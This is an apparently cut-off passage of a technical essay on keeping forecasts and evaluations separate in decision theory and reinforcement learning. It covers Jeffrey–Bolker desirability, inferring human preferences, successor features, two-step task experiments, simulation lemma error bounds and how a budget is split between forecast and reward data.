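### Probability and desirability in Jeffrey's theory

In Savage's theory, an observer can at least state the assumption that a prize is worth the same in every state. Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the main theorem, has no separate prizes, so the assumption can't be stated there. Instead, people rank propositions by how welcome they would be as news. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true, so every value already includes a forecast.

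Suppose a woman expects to hear next week whether she has been promoted, kept in her present job or dismissed. The table gives two accounts of her state of mind.

| | Promoted | Kept on | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First account: probability | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| First account: desirability | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Second account: probability | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Second account: desirability | 1⅓ | 0 | −4 |

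Both accounts rank every piece of news she might receive in the same order. For instance, "promoted or dismissed" has a desirability of 0 in both, the same as "kept on". But in the first account, she thinks promotion and dismissal are equally likely, and she would dislike dismissal as much as she would enjoy promotion. In the second, she thinks promotion is three times as likely as dismissal, but she would dislike dismissal three times as much as she would enjoy promotion.

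Bolker's theorem describes all such rival accounts. If P is a probability, D a desirability and X a proposition, the alternatives have the form

P′(X) = P(X) × (cD(X) + d) and D′(X) = (aD(X) + b) / (cD(X) + d),

where ad − bc is positive, cD(X) + d is positive for every X, and P′ still adds up to 1. The second account uses a = d = 1, b = 0 and c = ¼. The two accounts even disagree about which of two events is more likely, although both rest on the same ranking of the same propositions. The ambiguity disappears if desirability has no upper or lower limit, because cD(X) + d would then turn negative somewhere unless c were zero. Few people's preferences obviously go on without limit in both directions. Joyce restored uniqueness by also using the person's judgements about which propositions are more likely than others. Those judgements come from asking her, so they are not evidence from choice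 alone.

### Machines that infer goals from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine tries to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. Most methods assume that the person acts optimally or close to it, with only random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a machine could learn without that assumption. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. The machine observes the policy and has to infer both R and the planner from it.

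Watching choices cannot separate forecasts from values, even if the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly. For any policy and any reward function, some planner (a rule that turns rewards into policies) connects them, such as one that produces that policy whatever the reward. Consider an operator who always releases water before a storm. She may be a good planner who dislikes floods, or a bad one who likes floods but always acts to prevent them. She may be acting out of habit and want nothing at all, or she may be a perfect planner whose only wish is to do exactly what she does. Watching her at other reservoirs would not show which explanation is right, because each can be extended to cover whatever she does there. A machine built to serve her therefore risks serving her badly. Whatever policy it adopts, some reward function consistent with all its observations gives it at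 least half the largest possible regret.

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. Reversing the signs of both takes only a few extra symbols, so the operator who dislikes floods and her perverse double are about equally simple. The explanation from habit is at least as simple, since a short program can turn any description of the operator into her policy and then attach a reward of zero.

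Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic description of a person would be much longer than these empty ones, because it would have to specify every bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They prove the result about reversing signs, assuming a reasonable programming language, and that result alone shows that simplicity cannot distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

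People often read each other's wishes with some success and a fair amount of agreement. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how badly they plan, and that a machine would need some too. They call these normative assumptions, and cite an early attempt to use one, *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases* (2019), which starts from a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who errs systematically. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examined how accurate such a planner has to be. It showed that, in the worst case, a small error in the planner can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong, but that under further conditions the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the planner. So a machine may be able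 to learn a good deal from behaviour if its model of human error is roughly right, but it has to get that model from another source.

### When a mistaken forecast passes for a value

Developers often train a reward model, a learned evaluation function, on people's judgements about which of two actions is better. Suppose a judge with the original operator's values (100 for "fine", 70 for a shortage and 0 for a flood) compares releasing with holding. She thinks holding carries a 10% risk of a flood, so she prefers it by 90 to 89. The risk is really 15%, so by her own values holding scores only 85 and she should have preferred releasing.

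A machine that knows the true risks, and assumes that she knows them too, has to explain her answer by her tastes. If it takes her scores for "fine" and a shortage as given, it will look for a flood score f that makes holding at least as good as releasing:

85 + 0.15f ≥ 89 + 0.02f.

This requires f to be at least 31, so the machine records her mistake about the weather as a tolerance of floods. The error will also affect decisions in which nobody has misjudged anything. The judge would accept a flood risk of up to 30% to avoid a certain shortage, but the machine, acting on her behalf, would accept about 43%. Asking her for more comparisons of the same kind will not help as long as she misjudges the risk in the same way.

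Researchers have manipulated judges' forecasts to study this kind of error, and developers can guard against it by asking different questions. They can ask the judge to compare a shortage that is certain to happen with a 30% risk of a flood. If she accepts the 30% figure, her answer need not depend on her own opinion of the weather. They can also ask her separately how likely she thinks a flood is after each action. If she said 10% for holding, the developers would know that she had misjudged the risk and that they should leave the flood's score at 0.

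## What is gained by keeping the steps apart?

A decision-maker who keeps the forecast and the scores separate can revise either one when it goes out of date and reuse the other. The reservoir operator did this when she changed her score for a flood but kept her forecast.

The saving grows with the number of cases. An operator who forecasts for five kinds of weather and works for four towns with different priorities needs nine tables, five for the forecasts and four for the priorities. If she used rules of thumb, she would need twenty, one for each combination of weather and town, and a fifth town would add five more.

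Old forecasts help only if they cover what people now value. If the town starts to care about the salmon downstream, a forecast of "fine", "shortage" and "flood" is no use, because it doesn't predict what will happen to the fish.

### Checking each part against its own evidence

The operator can test her forecasts against events. If they are accurate, about one in ten of the storms in which she held the water and put the flood risk at 10% should have ended in a flood. She would need roughly 150 to 200 such storms to tell a true risk of 15% from one of 10% with reasonable confidence. She also can't directly check what she expected from holding the water in the storms in which she released it.

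No event can show that her scores are false, so she has to test them by checking whether she accepts the choices they imply. She can do this without waiting for a storm. If she scores a shortage at 70, she should prefer a gamble with an 80% chance of "fine" and a 20% chance of a flood, which is worth 80, to a certain shortage. If she thinks about that gamble and still refuses it, she needs to revise her scores.

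A rule of thumb is harder to check. If the operator follows one, holds the water in ten storms and floods the valley twice, the council has no forecast to compare with the result. The two floods also don't prove the rule wrong, because a 10% risk of flooding in each storm would produce two or more floods in ten storms about a quarter of the time.

Engineers have long valued this kind of separation in robots. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical design, which divides a robot's control system into perception, state estimation, planning and low-level control. Engineers can design, validate and replace each module on its own, and can inspect what passes between modules to find a fault. But they still have to test the whole system, because errors in one module affect the next, and a forecaster that passes its own test may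 still be little help in choosing actions. For example, a video model can generate a convincing future that the robot has no way to bring about. Partly because of these problems, many robotics researchers now train a single model to predict the future and choose the action together.

### Learning each part from different data

Evidence about what causes floods usually comes from different sources than evidence about how bad floods are. River and rainfall archives help explain the causes but contain no judgements. A survey of residents can show how bad floods are, even if none of the residents knows any hydrology. Records of past operators' choices are so hard to interpret because they mix the two kinds of evidence.

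Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, argues for the same division in machine learning. In some robotics work, one network generates a video of what would follow the robot's action, and a separate network that processes images and text rates the video for success. Researchers can train the video network on recordings of any activity, including failures, and Yang argues that data on outcomes is often cheaper to collect than expert demonstrations. The same physical laws also apply to every task, so recordings from all tasks could improve a single forecaster. Most earlier work trained a separate model for each task and so lost that benefit.

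However, recordings made while pursuing one goal may lack the data needed for another. The Push-T robot had almost always moved towards the block, so its world model was little help when it had to avoid the block. One remedy is to gather data with no particular goal in mind.

### Exploring before the goal is known

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much experience this takes. A learner first acts in an unfamiliar environment without rewards, for a number of episodes of H steps each, and records which states follow which actions. It then receives a reward function and, without acting any further, must use its records to find a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. The records must be good enough for any reward function, including one that an adversary picks after seeing them.

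A learner that wanders at random can take exponentially long to reach a remote part of the environment, so the algorithm explores more deliberately:

1. For each state and each step of the episode, it invents a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. It then uses a standard learning method to find policies that get there.
2. It repeatedly picks one of these policies at random, follows it for an episode and records what happens.
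3. From the records, it estimates the probability of each next state after each action.
4. When the real reward function arrives, it plans with those estimates.

The learner can ignore states it can hardly ever reach. If even the best policy for reaching a state gets there only once in a million episodes, that state has almost no effect on the value of any policy. An enormous reward could change that, but the analysis limits rewards to between 0 and 1.

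With S states and A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes needed is about

- S × A × H² / ε² if the learner knows the goal in advance;
- at least S² × A × H² / ε² if it learns the goal only afterwards.

Not knowing the goal therefore multiplies the number of episodes needed by at least S, which is 100 in an environment with 100 states. The algorithm by Jin and colleagues matches the S² factor but needs more episodes when H is large. Not knowing the goal requires more episodes because the learner has to estimate the probabilities of all S next states for each action in each state, whereas a learner with a known goal only has to estimate the average value of what comes next.

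The learner needs less data if it has to serve only a limited number of goals. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites an algorithm whose data requirement for N reward functions grows with the logarithm of N instead of with an extra factor of S, the number of states. A thousand goals then require only about three times as much data as ten. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) reports no penalty like the extra factor of S in linear Markov decision processes, where a fixed set of features determines both the transitions and the rewards.

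These formulas give every episode the same weight, however much harm it does. A learner with no information about which states are good or bad will try to reach every state it can, and at the reservoir that would include flooding the valley several times. This kind of exploration is best suited to simulators and to places where mistakes do little harm.

Animals also learn without rewards. A rat that has wandered through an empty maze can later find food there faster than a rat new to the maze. Psychologists call this latent learning. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models it with a kind of forecast that the animal stores instead of recalculating each time.

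### Successor features

Working through every possible future takes time. In 1993 the neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed storing part of the answer. For each state, the learner keeps a count of how often it expects to visit every other state if it follows its usual policy, discounting later visits in the same way as later rewards. This set of counts is the successor representation. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the formula for the value of a state:

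V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × r(s′), summed over all states s′,

where M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ after starting in s, and r(s′) is the reward there. If the rewards change, the learner puts the new ones into the formula and has the new values at once.

Listing every state is impractical in a large environment. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of states with a short list of features. They wrote the reward at each step as a weighted sum of features, r = φ · w, where φ describes what happened and w says how much each feature is worth. The score of an action under a policy π is then

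Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w, where ψ(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …].

The numbers in ψ are the successor features. Each is the expected discounted total of one feature if the learner takes action a and then follows π. The successor features contain the forecast, and w contains the evaluation.

Suppose an animal at a fork cares about food and water. Going left gives it totals of 3 for food and 1 for water, and going right gives it 1 for food and 4 for water.

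| Weights (food, water) | Left (3, 1) | Right (1, 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry: (1, 0.5) | 3.5 | 3 | Left |
| Thirsty: (0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 4.5 | Right |

The animal can switch from one choice to the other as soon as it becomes thirsty, without exploring again or planning any steps.

These totals hold for only one policy and one set of transitions. Suppose the path on the right leads to a second fork, with a stream one way and a food store the other. The animal learned its totals while thirsty, when it always went on to the stream. Its stored totals for going right are based on that turn, so when it is hungry it goes left for 3.5. If it had gone to the food store instead, its totals for going right would have been (5, 0). An animal that planned each step would go right when hungry and get 5. The totals also go out of date if the stream dries up, and those for the first fork stay wrong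 until the animal walks the whole route again or recalculates them.

Barreto and colleagues reduced the first problem by storing totals for several policies. At each state, the learner scores every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest score. If the animal has also kept the totals from an earlier hungry spell, it will find the 5. They proved that the resulting policy does at least as well on the new goal as any of the stored policies, apart from estimation errors. They also limited how far it can fall short of the best policy:

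loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (d × φ_max + ε),

where d is the distance between the new weights and the closest weights for which it has stored an optimal policy, φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector, and ε is the largest error in the scores. With γ at 0.9, the multiplier is 20, so the guarantee is useful only if the learner has already dealt with a very similar goal.

The gains were large in one simulation, in which a learner moved through four rooms, picking up or avoiding three kinds of object on its way to a goal. The value of each kind changed every 20,000 steps, for a total of 250 tasks. The learner with successor features collected more than twice the average reward of a second learner that also reused its old policies but couldn't recalculate their values for the new rewards. The second learner collected about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning, which learns a direct score for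 each action. The comparison between the first two learners is the fairer measure of what the separation adds, because both reused old policies. The learner with successor features worked out the new values from the rewards it received, so nobody had to supply them.

In a second experiment, a simulated arm trained on only four of the 12 targets it had to reach, and its performance on the other eight improved as well. This is weaker evidence of flexibility, because the researchers had specified in advance what might matter by using the distance to each of the 12 targets as the features.

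### Habits and goals in rats

Changing how much an animal values an outcome can also show how it makes its choices. In the early 1980s the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food, then made the food unpleasant by following it with an injection that caused nausea. Afterwards they gave the rats the lever again but delivered no food, so the rats could not learn during the test that pressing led to food they now disliked.

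A rat that pressed the lever because it expected food should press less once it no longer wanted that food, while a rat that had only learned to press would go on pressing, since nothing bad had ever followed a press. Rats with moderate training did press less, but after long training rats tended to carry on much as before. Psychologists call the behaviour of the moderately trained rats goal-directed and that of the heavily trained rats a habit. The corresponding terms in reinforcement learning are model-based, for choices that use a forecast of what each action leads to, and model-free, for choices that use scores learned directly for each action.

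### The two-step task

In people, the best-known test is the two-step task that Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*. Seventeen people each did 201 trials. On each trial, a person first chose between two Tibetan characters. One character led to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen 30% of the time, and the other had the opposite odds. On the coloured screen, the person made a second choice that might pay money. The chances of a payment drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning.

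Trials with an unusual transition are the informative ones. Suppose a person picks the "pink" character, lands on blue anyway and wins money. Simple reinforcement favours picking the same character again, because a reward followed that choice. But suppose the win leads her to think that blue pays 80% of the time and pink 50%. The "pink" character is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59 and the "blue" character 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.71, so someone who uses the transition odds should switch.

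The participants used both strategies. A reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been a common one. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weight was 39% on model-based values and 61% on model-free ones. In brain scans, signals in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, also reflected both kinds of value, in proportions that matched people's choices. Researchers had associated these signals with model-free learning, so the result makes it less likely that the brain has a separate model-free system that ignores the structure of the task.

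Later work has made the 39% harder to interpret. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original task gave people little incentive to use a model-based strategy. Some may have been able to forecast but saw no point in the effort. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits*, showed by simulation that model-free strategies can look model-based under some conditions. For example, a person could learn the rule "if blue paid last time, pick the character that usually leads to blue" and apply it without comparing any forecasts. Researchers have also used many variants of the task, and *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* warns that changing the task's structure changes the pattern of choices expected from each strategy.

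A person who has stored where each character usually leads, called a successor representation, can combine that with the latest payments and will pass both the two-step task and the devaluation test. Those tests therefore show that people and rats can apply new values to what they already know, but not whether they plan step by step.

### When the route changes instead of the reward

In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) separated the two possibilities by changing the transitions as well as the rewards. In their first experiment, 58 people watched sequences of three pictures that ended in different rewards, and learned which starting picture led to more reward. The researchers then showed them only the later parts of the sequences, with the rewards at the ends swapped in some games and the links between the middle and final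 pictures swapped in others. Either change made the other starting picture the better one. People then said which starting picture they preferred.

A second experiment, with 88 people in the analysis, used choices between the rooms of a castle and added a third change. A large new reward appeared in a room that people had learned to pass up, so that the best later choice was now different. This is the position of the hungry animal whose stored totals assume that it will turn towards the stream. The strategies predict different results:

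| What the person uses | Adapts to changed rewards? | Adapts to changed links? | Adapts when the best later choice changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scores | No | No | No |
| Stored totals for the old policy | Yes | No | No |
| Step-by-step forecasts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People adapted to all three changes, but best to changed rewards. In the castle, the odds of switching to the better first choice were about twice as high after the rewards changed as after either of the other changes. None of the three strategies alone would produce this pattern, but a mixture of stored totals and step-by-step forecasting fitted the results well. In the first experiment, people also took longer to answer after the links changed, as they would if they had to work out the new route.

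The new reward in the castle tested whether people are slower to learn about links than about rewards. The links stayed the same, yet people did about as badly as when the links changed.

Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, repeated the test online with 520 people in a more lifelike setting. Half of the participants were high-risk drinkers. Some participants moved through a virtual bar to collect drinks, and the others moved through a virtual flat to collect cash. Step-by-step forecasting, direct scoring and a standard mixture of the two all failed to explain their choices. A forecaster that learns about rewards faster than about links could still explain them, but the researchers thought it more likely that people stored totals based on random choices instead of on their usual policy.

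Totals of that kind depend less on old habits. If the animal at the fork assumes that it is equally likely to turn towards the stream or the food store, its totals for going right are the average of (1, 4) and (5, 0), which is (3, 2). When it is hungry, these are worth 4, so it correctly goes right.

Simulations in the same study showed a weakness in the test. Simulated learners with an ordinary successor representation produced the expected pattern only when they discounted later rewards heavily. With weaker discounting, they failed to adapt to any of the changes, so a person who uses stored totals could look like one who relies on direct scores.

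In Musial and colleagues' study, both high-risk and low-risk drinkers appeared to rely less on stored totals and more on direct scores in the bar than in the flat. The researchers had expected high-risk drinkers to rely more on stored totals than low-risk drinkers, especially in the bar, but found no such difference.

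## How does an error in each step reach the decision?

A decision-maker who separates forecasts from values can be wrong about either. The reservoir operator estimated a 10% risk of a flood if she holds the water, and scored a flood at 0. Suppose the risk is really 12%, and the people of the valley, for whom she decides, would score a flood at −100. She scores holding the water at 90, but its true value is 0.88 × 100 + 0.12 × (−100) = 76.

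### Splitting the error in a score

Let P and U be the correct probabilities and scores, and P′ and U′ the ones the system uses. The score of an action then exceeds its true value by

The error in an action's expected utility is Σ (P′ − P) × U + Σ P × (U′ − U) + Σ (P′ − P) × (U′ − U), with each term summed over all outcomes.

Multiplying out the brackets leaves Σ P′ × U′ − Σ P × U, which is the score minus the true value. For holding the water, the three sums are:

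- Forecast error: 0.02 × 100 + (−0.02) × (−100) = 4. In every hundred storms, the operator expects two good results that will really be floods.
- Evaluation error: 0.12 × 100 = 12. She scores each flood 100 points too high.
- Overlap: (−0.02) × 100 = −2. The 12 assumes that she applied her lenient score to floods in 12% of storms, but she forecast them in only 10%.

Together they make up the gap of 14. Because of the overlap, the effect of one mistake depends on the other. An operator who scored a flood at 100, the same as "fine", would give holding a score of 100 no matter how wrong her weather forecast was.

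Suppose her forecast for releasing the water, which includes a 2% risk of a flood, is correct. The table shows how both scores change as she corrects her mistakes.

| | Hold | Release | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own forecast and scores | 90 | 89 | Hold |
| Forecast corrected | 88 | 89 | Release |
| Flood score corrected | 80 | 87 | Release |
| Both corrected | 76 | 87 | Release |

Either correction alone is enough to make her release, even though correcting only the forecast leaves her score for holding 12 points too high.

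### When does an error change the choice?

The operator overrates holding by 14 points and releasing by 2. The difference of 12 is larger than releasing's true advantage of 11, so she wrongly holds and has a regret of 11. Overrating both options by 14 would not have changed their ranking.

A decision-maker usually knows, at best, a limit on the errors. If no score is off by more than ε, the best action scores at least its true value minus ε, and every other action scores at most its true value plus ε. The best action therefore keeps the highest score if its true value is more than 2ε above the runner-up's. For example, with true values of 100 and 70 and errors of up to 14, the best action scores at least 86 and the other at most 84. If the gap is smaller, the choice may be wrong, but the regret is at most 2ε. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves both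 results for software agents that choose which of several computer programs to run.

The argument also applies to the gap between the scores, which the decision-maker can see. The operator's scores were one point apart, so she could have relied on her choice only if she was sure that neither was off by more than half a point.

How much accuracy a system needs therefore depends on how often its best two actions are close. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) deals with this by assuming a limit on how much of a learner's experience comes from states where the gap between the best two actions is small. But a mistake does little harm when the two actions are very close. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) points out that random errors do the most harm when the gap is about as large as the errors. The table gives an example with two actions. The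 error in the difference between their scores is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| True gap | Chance of choosing the worse action | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 0.46 |
| 7.5 | 23% | 1.7 |
| 30 | 0.1% | 0.04 |

A large gap in value between the best action and the others gives less protection against errors when decisions come in sequence. A learner that calculates the value of one state from its estimate for the next passes errors back to earlier states, so a much worse action can look best if it leads to a part of the environment that the learner badly overrates.

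### The simulation lemma

Forecast errors also build up when a system predicts several steps ahead, because each prediction starts from the one before. Suppose an operator forecasts a storm hour by hour for ten hours, and each hourly forecast puts up to 1% of the probability on the wrong outcomes. The final forecast can misplace up to 10%. If she scores only the final result, an error in her scoring is added once rather than at every hour.

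In a Markov decision process every step has its own reward, and a forecast error at one step can harm all the later ones. The standard result on this is the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) credits to a 2002 paper by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. The lemma measures forecast error by total variation, the amount of probability that must be moved between outcomes to make the forecast correct. For the operator who forecast a 10% risk of a flood when the true risk was 12%, this is 0.02.

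Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let e_r be the largest error in any reward, and e_p the largest total-variation error in any forecast of the next state. For any policy, the value that the system calculates then differs from the true value by at most

e_r/(1 − γ) + γe_p/(1 − γ)².

The proof compares one policy's true value in each state, V(s), with the system's estimate, V′(s). The reward r(s) depends only on the present state, so a wrong forecast affects only later rewards. Let D be the largest difference between V′ and V in any state.

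1. The value of a state is its reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. So V′(s) − V(s) = r′(s) − r(s) + γ × (Σ P′V′ − Σ PV).
2. The last bracket equals Σ P′(V′ − V) + Σ (P′ − P)V.
3. The difference between the rewards is at most e_r. The sum Σ P′(V′ − V) is an average of differences that are all at most D, so it is at most D too.
4. Every value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is the discounted total of a reward of 1 at every step. Moving a share e_p of the probability from one state to another therefore changes the average value by at most e_p/(1 − γ).
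5. Putting these together, D ≤ e_r + γD + γe_p/(1 − γ). Subtracting γD from both sides and dividing by 1 − γ gives the result.

If the reward and forecast errors are both 0.01 and γ is 0.9, values can be as high as 10, and the limit on the resulting error is 1, with 0.1 from the rewards and 0.9 from the forecasts. With γ at 0.99, values can be as high as 100, and the limit is also 100, with 1 from the rewards and 99 from the forecasts, so it rules nothing out.

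The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count. Reward and forecast errors can both occur at each of these steps, but each forecast error may also leave the system in the wrong state for the rest of the horizon, so the forecast part of the limit grows with the square of the effective horizon. Luo and colleagues conclude that reward errors are less serious than forecast errors. They add that, for the same reason, some researchers have their models predict fewer than ten steps ahead.

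Their comparison holds for errors of equal size. A reward model trained without any examples of floods might be wrong about one by 0.5. If forecast errors were still 0.01 and γ were 0.9, reward errors would account for 5 of the total limit of 5.9.

### How pessimistic is the lemma?

The proof allows the model to misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, so after more than a hundred steps it has misplaced more than all of it. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, removed this double counting by tracking the probability on which the model and the world still agree. At least 99% of it survives each step, so at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, is left after a hundred steps. They replaced the old limit with

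1/(1 − γ) − (1 − e_r)/(1 − γ(1 − e_p)).

If both errors are 0.01, this lowers the limit from 1 to 0.92 when γ is 0.9 and from 100 to about 50 when γ is 0.99.

No formula that uses only e_r, e_p and γ can give a tighter limit, because Lobel and Parr found a case that reaches this one. The world in their example has two states and never moves between them. The good state gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the bad state gives 0. The model gives the good state a reward of 0.99 and a 1% chance per step of turning permanently into the bad one. With γ at 0.99, the good state's true value is 100, but its value under the model is about 50.

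These limits apply to a single policy. A planner chooses among policies, and it may overrate the one it picks and underrate the one it should have picked, so its regret can be up to twice the limit. At γ = 0.99, even the improved limit then allows a regret of 100, so it doesn't exclude any possible regret.

A learner that stores values can do even worse. If its stored values are off by up to ε and it chooses by looking one step ahead, it can lose up to 2γε at every decision, or 2γε/(1 − γ) in total. The total is 18ε when γ is 0.9 and 198ε when γ is 0.99. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves this bound, including for decision-makers who do not simply average over outcomes.

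Real errors usually do much less damage than the lemma allows, partly because it assumes the largest forecast error at every step. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) weights each error by how often the policy encounters it. Suppose γ is 0.99, the only forecast errors are errors of 0.01 in one state, and the policy's discounted visits to that state total 2. The errors can change the policy's value by at most 0.99/0.01 × 2 × 0.01 = 1.98, compared with 99 if they occurred in every state. This reduction disappears if the planner chooses a policy that keeps returning to that state, perhaps because the model overestimates the state's value.

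Developers also can't measure the largest error over all states, but they can measure the average error on their recordings. Luo and colleagues give a version of the lemma that uses this average and adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the recordings. That term also grows with the square of the horizon. A low average error is therefore little reassurance about a policy that behaves very differently from the demonstrators.

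A decision can be right even when the estimated values behind it are wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tests this on the choice between keeping and replacing an engine at low and at high mileage. A learner estimated how mileage changes, using between 25 and 5,000 observations of each action at each mileage, with 200 runs per sample size. As the samples grew, the average error in its values fell from 0.50 to 0.036. The simulation lemma's upper bound on that error fell from 14.0 to 1.02, staying about 28 times as large as the actual error. In every run, even with the smallest samples, the learner found the right policy of keeping the engine at low mileage and replacing it at high mileage. The problem has only two states and two actions, so the result shows that errors in value can be harmless, but not that they usually are.

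### Errors that fade and errors that grow

The simulation lemma treats all environments with the same discount factor alike, but some mistakes correct themselves. If the operator forecasts too high a water level and the excess would have run over the spillway anyway, her forecast for next week may still be right. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, take this into account for systems that train a policy inside a learned world model and score its behaviour with a learned reward model. They measure a forecast error, e_f, by the distance between the predicted and actual next states, and prove that the value of a policy is off by at most

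e_r/(1 − γ) + e_f × γL_r(1 + L_π) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))).

The three constants describe how sensitive the system is. L_f is the largest factor by which a small difference in the state or action can be multiplied in the next state. L_r is the corresponding factor for the reward, and L_π is the largest factor by which a difference in the state can be multiplied in the action.

With γ = 0.9, L_r = 1 and a policy that ignores the state (L_π = 0), the formula multiplies reward errors by 10. It multiplies forecast errors by 90 if differences between states don't shrink over time (L_f = 1), as in the simulation lemma, and by about 16 if those differences halve at each step (L_f = 0.5). A policy that reacts to the state can raise this factor because it responds to predictions that are already wrong. With L_π = 0.5 and L_f still at 0.5, the factor is about 42. The formula assumes that transitions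 between states are deterministic. It also assumes that γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1, so it doesn't cover systems in which small errors grow quickly.

Timor and colleagues checked the formula on 525 simulated cases, each with known errors in the forecasts and rewards. The actual error in value never exceeded the formula's limit, but in a typical case the limit was about 65 times the actual error. The ratio was about 29 for a standard control problem and 286 for a set of artificial environments. Each group also had a case in which the error came within about 0.1% of the limit, so dividing the limit by 65 would make it too low in some cases.

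### Dividing a budget between forecasts and values

Since the two errors have separate multipliers, a developer can work out how to split money between data for the forecasts and data for the evaluation. Data for the evaluation often costs more, because people have to supply the judgements. Suppose that forecast error shrinks as N^(−α) with N observations, and reward error as N^(−β). An extra dollar of forecast data, on top of x dollars already spent, lowers the forecast part of the limit by α/x times its present size, and the same holds for reward data with β. At the best split an extra dollar does equal good on either side, so

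spending on forecasts / spending on rewards = (α/β) × (forecast part of the limit / reward part of the limit).

Timor and colleagues derive this rule for numbers of observations instead of money. If both kinds of error shrink at the same rate and forecasts account for three-quarters of the limit, forecasts should get three-quarters of the money.

The two errors can shrink at very different rates as data increases. In an artificial environment whose state consisted of 12 numbers, ten times as much data reduced the squared error of the forecasts by 22% and that of the reward predictions by 89%. Predicting a single reward is probably easier than predicting 12 numbers, and other environments and networks would give other rates. If these rates held for the errors in the formula, a developer who collected ten times as much forecast data would need only about four times as much reward data to go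 with it. As the budget grew, a larger share would go to forecast data, because the reward error would soon be too small to matter.

The rule is better for deciding which way to shift the split between forecast and reward data than for calculating the exact split. It shifts the split towards reward data when people's judgements become cheaper or when later rewards count for less. But when the researchers calculated the split for 30 control problems from worst-case constants, the result always included far too much forecast data, typically by a factor of about 2,000. When they used measured sensitivities in 18 small test problems, the prediction was typically within about 6%. Measuring the sensitivities means recalculating the policy's value under deliberately altered models, which may be impractical for a large system.

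### Noise and bias in the evaluation

Errors of the same size can do very different amounts of harm, because averaging many people's evaluations reduces random errors but not shared ones. Suppose a hundred residents score a flood, and each is off by about 50 points at random, some too high and some too low. Their average will typically be within about 5 points of the right score. If they are all 100 points too lenient instead, their average will be 100 points too lenient, and asking ten thousand more residents who share that bias won't correct it.

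Timor and colleagues prove a similar result for REINFORCE, a basic training method that tries out a policy many times and makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. If the observed rewards contain random errors that average zero, the policy still moves in the right direction on average. The errors make each adjustment less precise, but the variance they add is inversely proportional to the number of trials. A systematic error pushes the policy in a wrong direction, and more trials do not reduce the push. The exception is a systematic error that adds the same total to every policy's reward, such as 5 extra points for every outcome in trials of equal length, because it makes no policy look better than another.

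Cheap, careless ratings can therefore be a reasonable purchase. For a fixed budget, the developer should choose the kind of rating with the lowest product of price and variance. Ratings that cost $1 per trial with a variance of 400 have a product of 400. Better ratings at $4 with a variance of 50 have a product of 200, so they are worth the extra money. With a variance of 150, their product would be 600 and they would not be worth it. If people disagree so much that care can't bring the variance below a certain level, the cheapest ratings may be the best buy. The calculation leaves out the cost of running the trials, and it fails if the cheap raters share a misconception.

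The proof requires a fresh random error each time the system receives a reward. A trained reward model doesn't meet this condition, because it gives the same outcome the same score every time. If a few random labeling errors cause it to score floods too high, it will do so in every trial, and the error will act as a bias. More trials with the same reward model would only fit the policy more closely to the wrong scores, so the developer would need new labels to average the error out.

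## Should the forecast be complete, limited to what matters, or left out?

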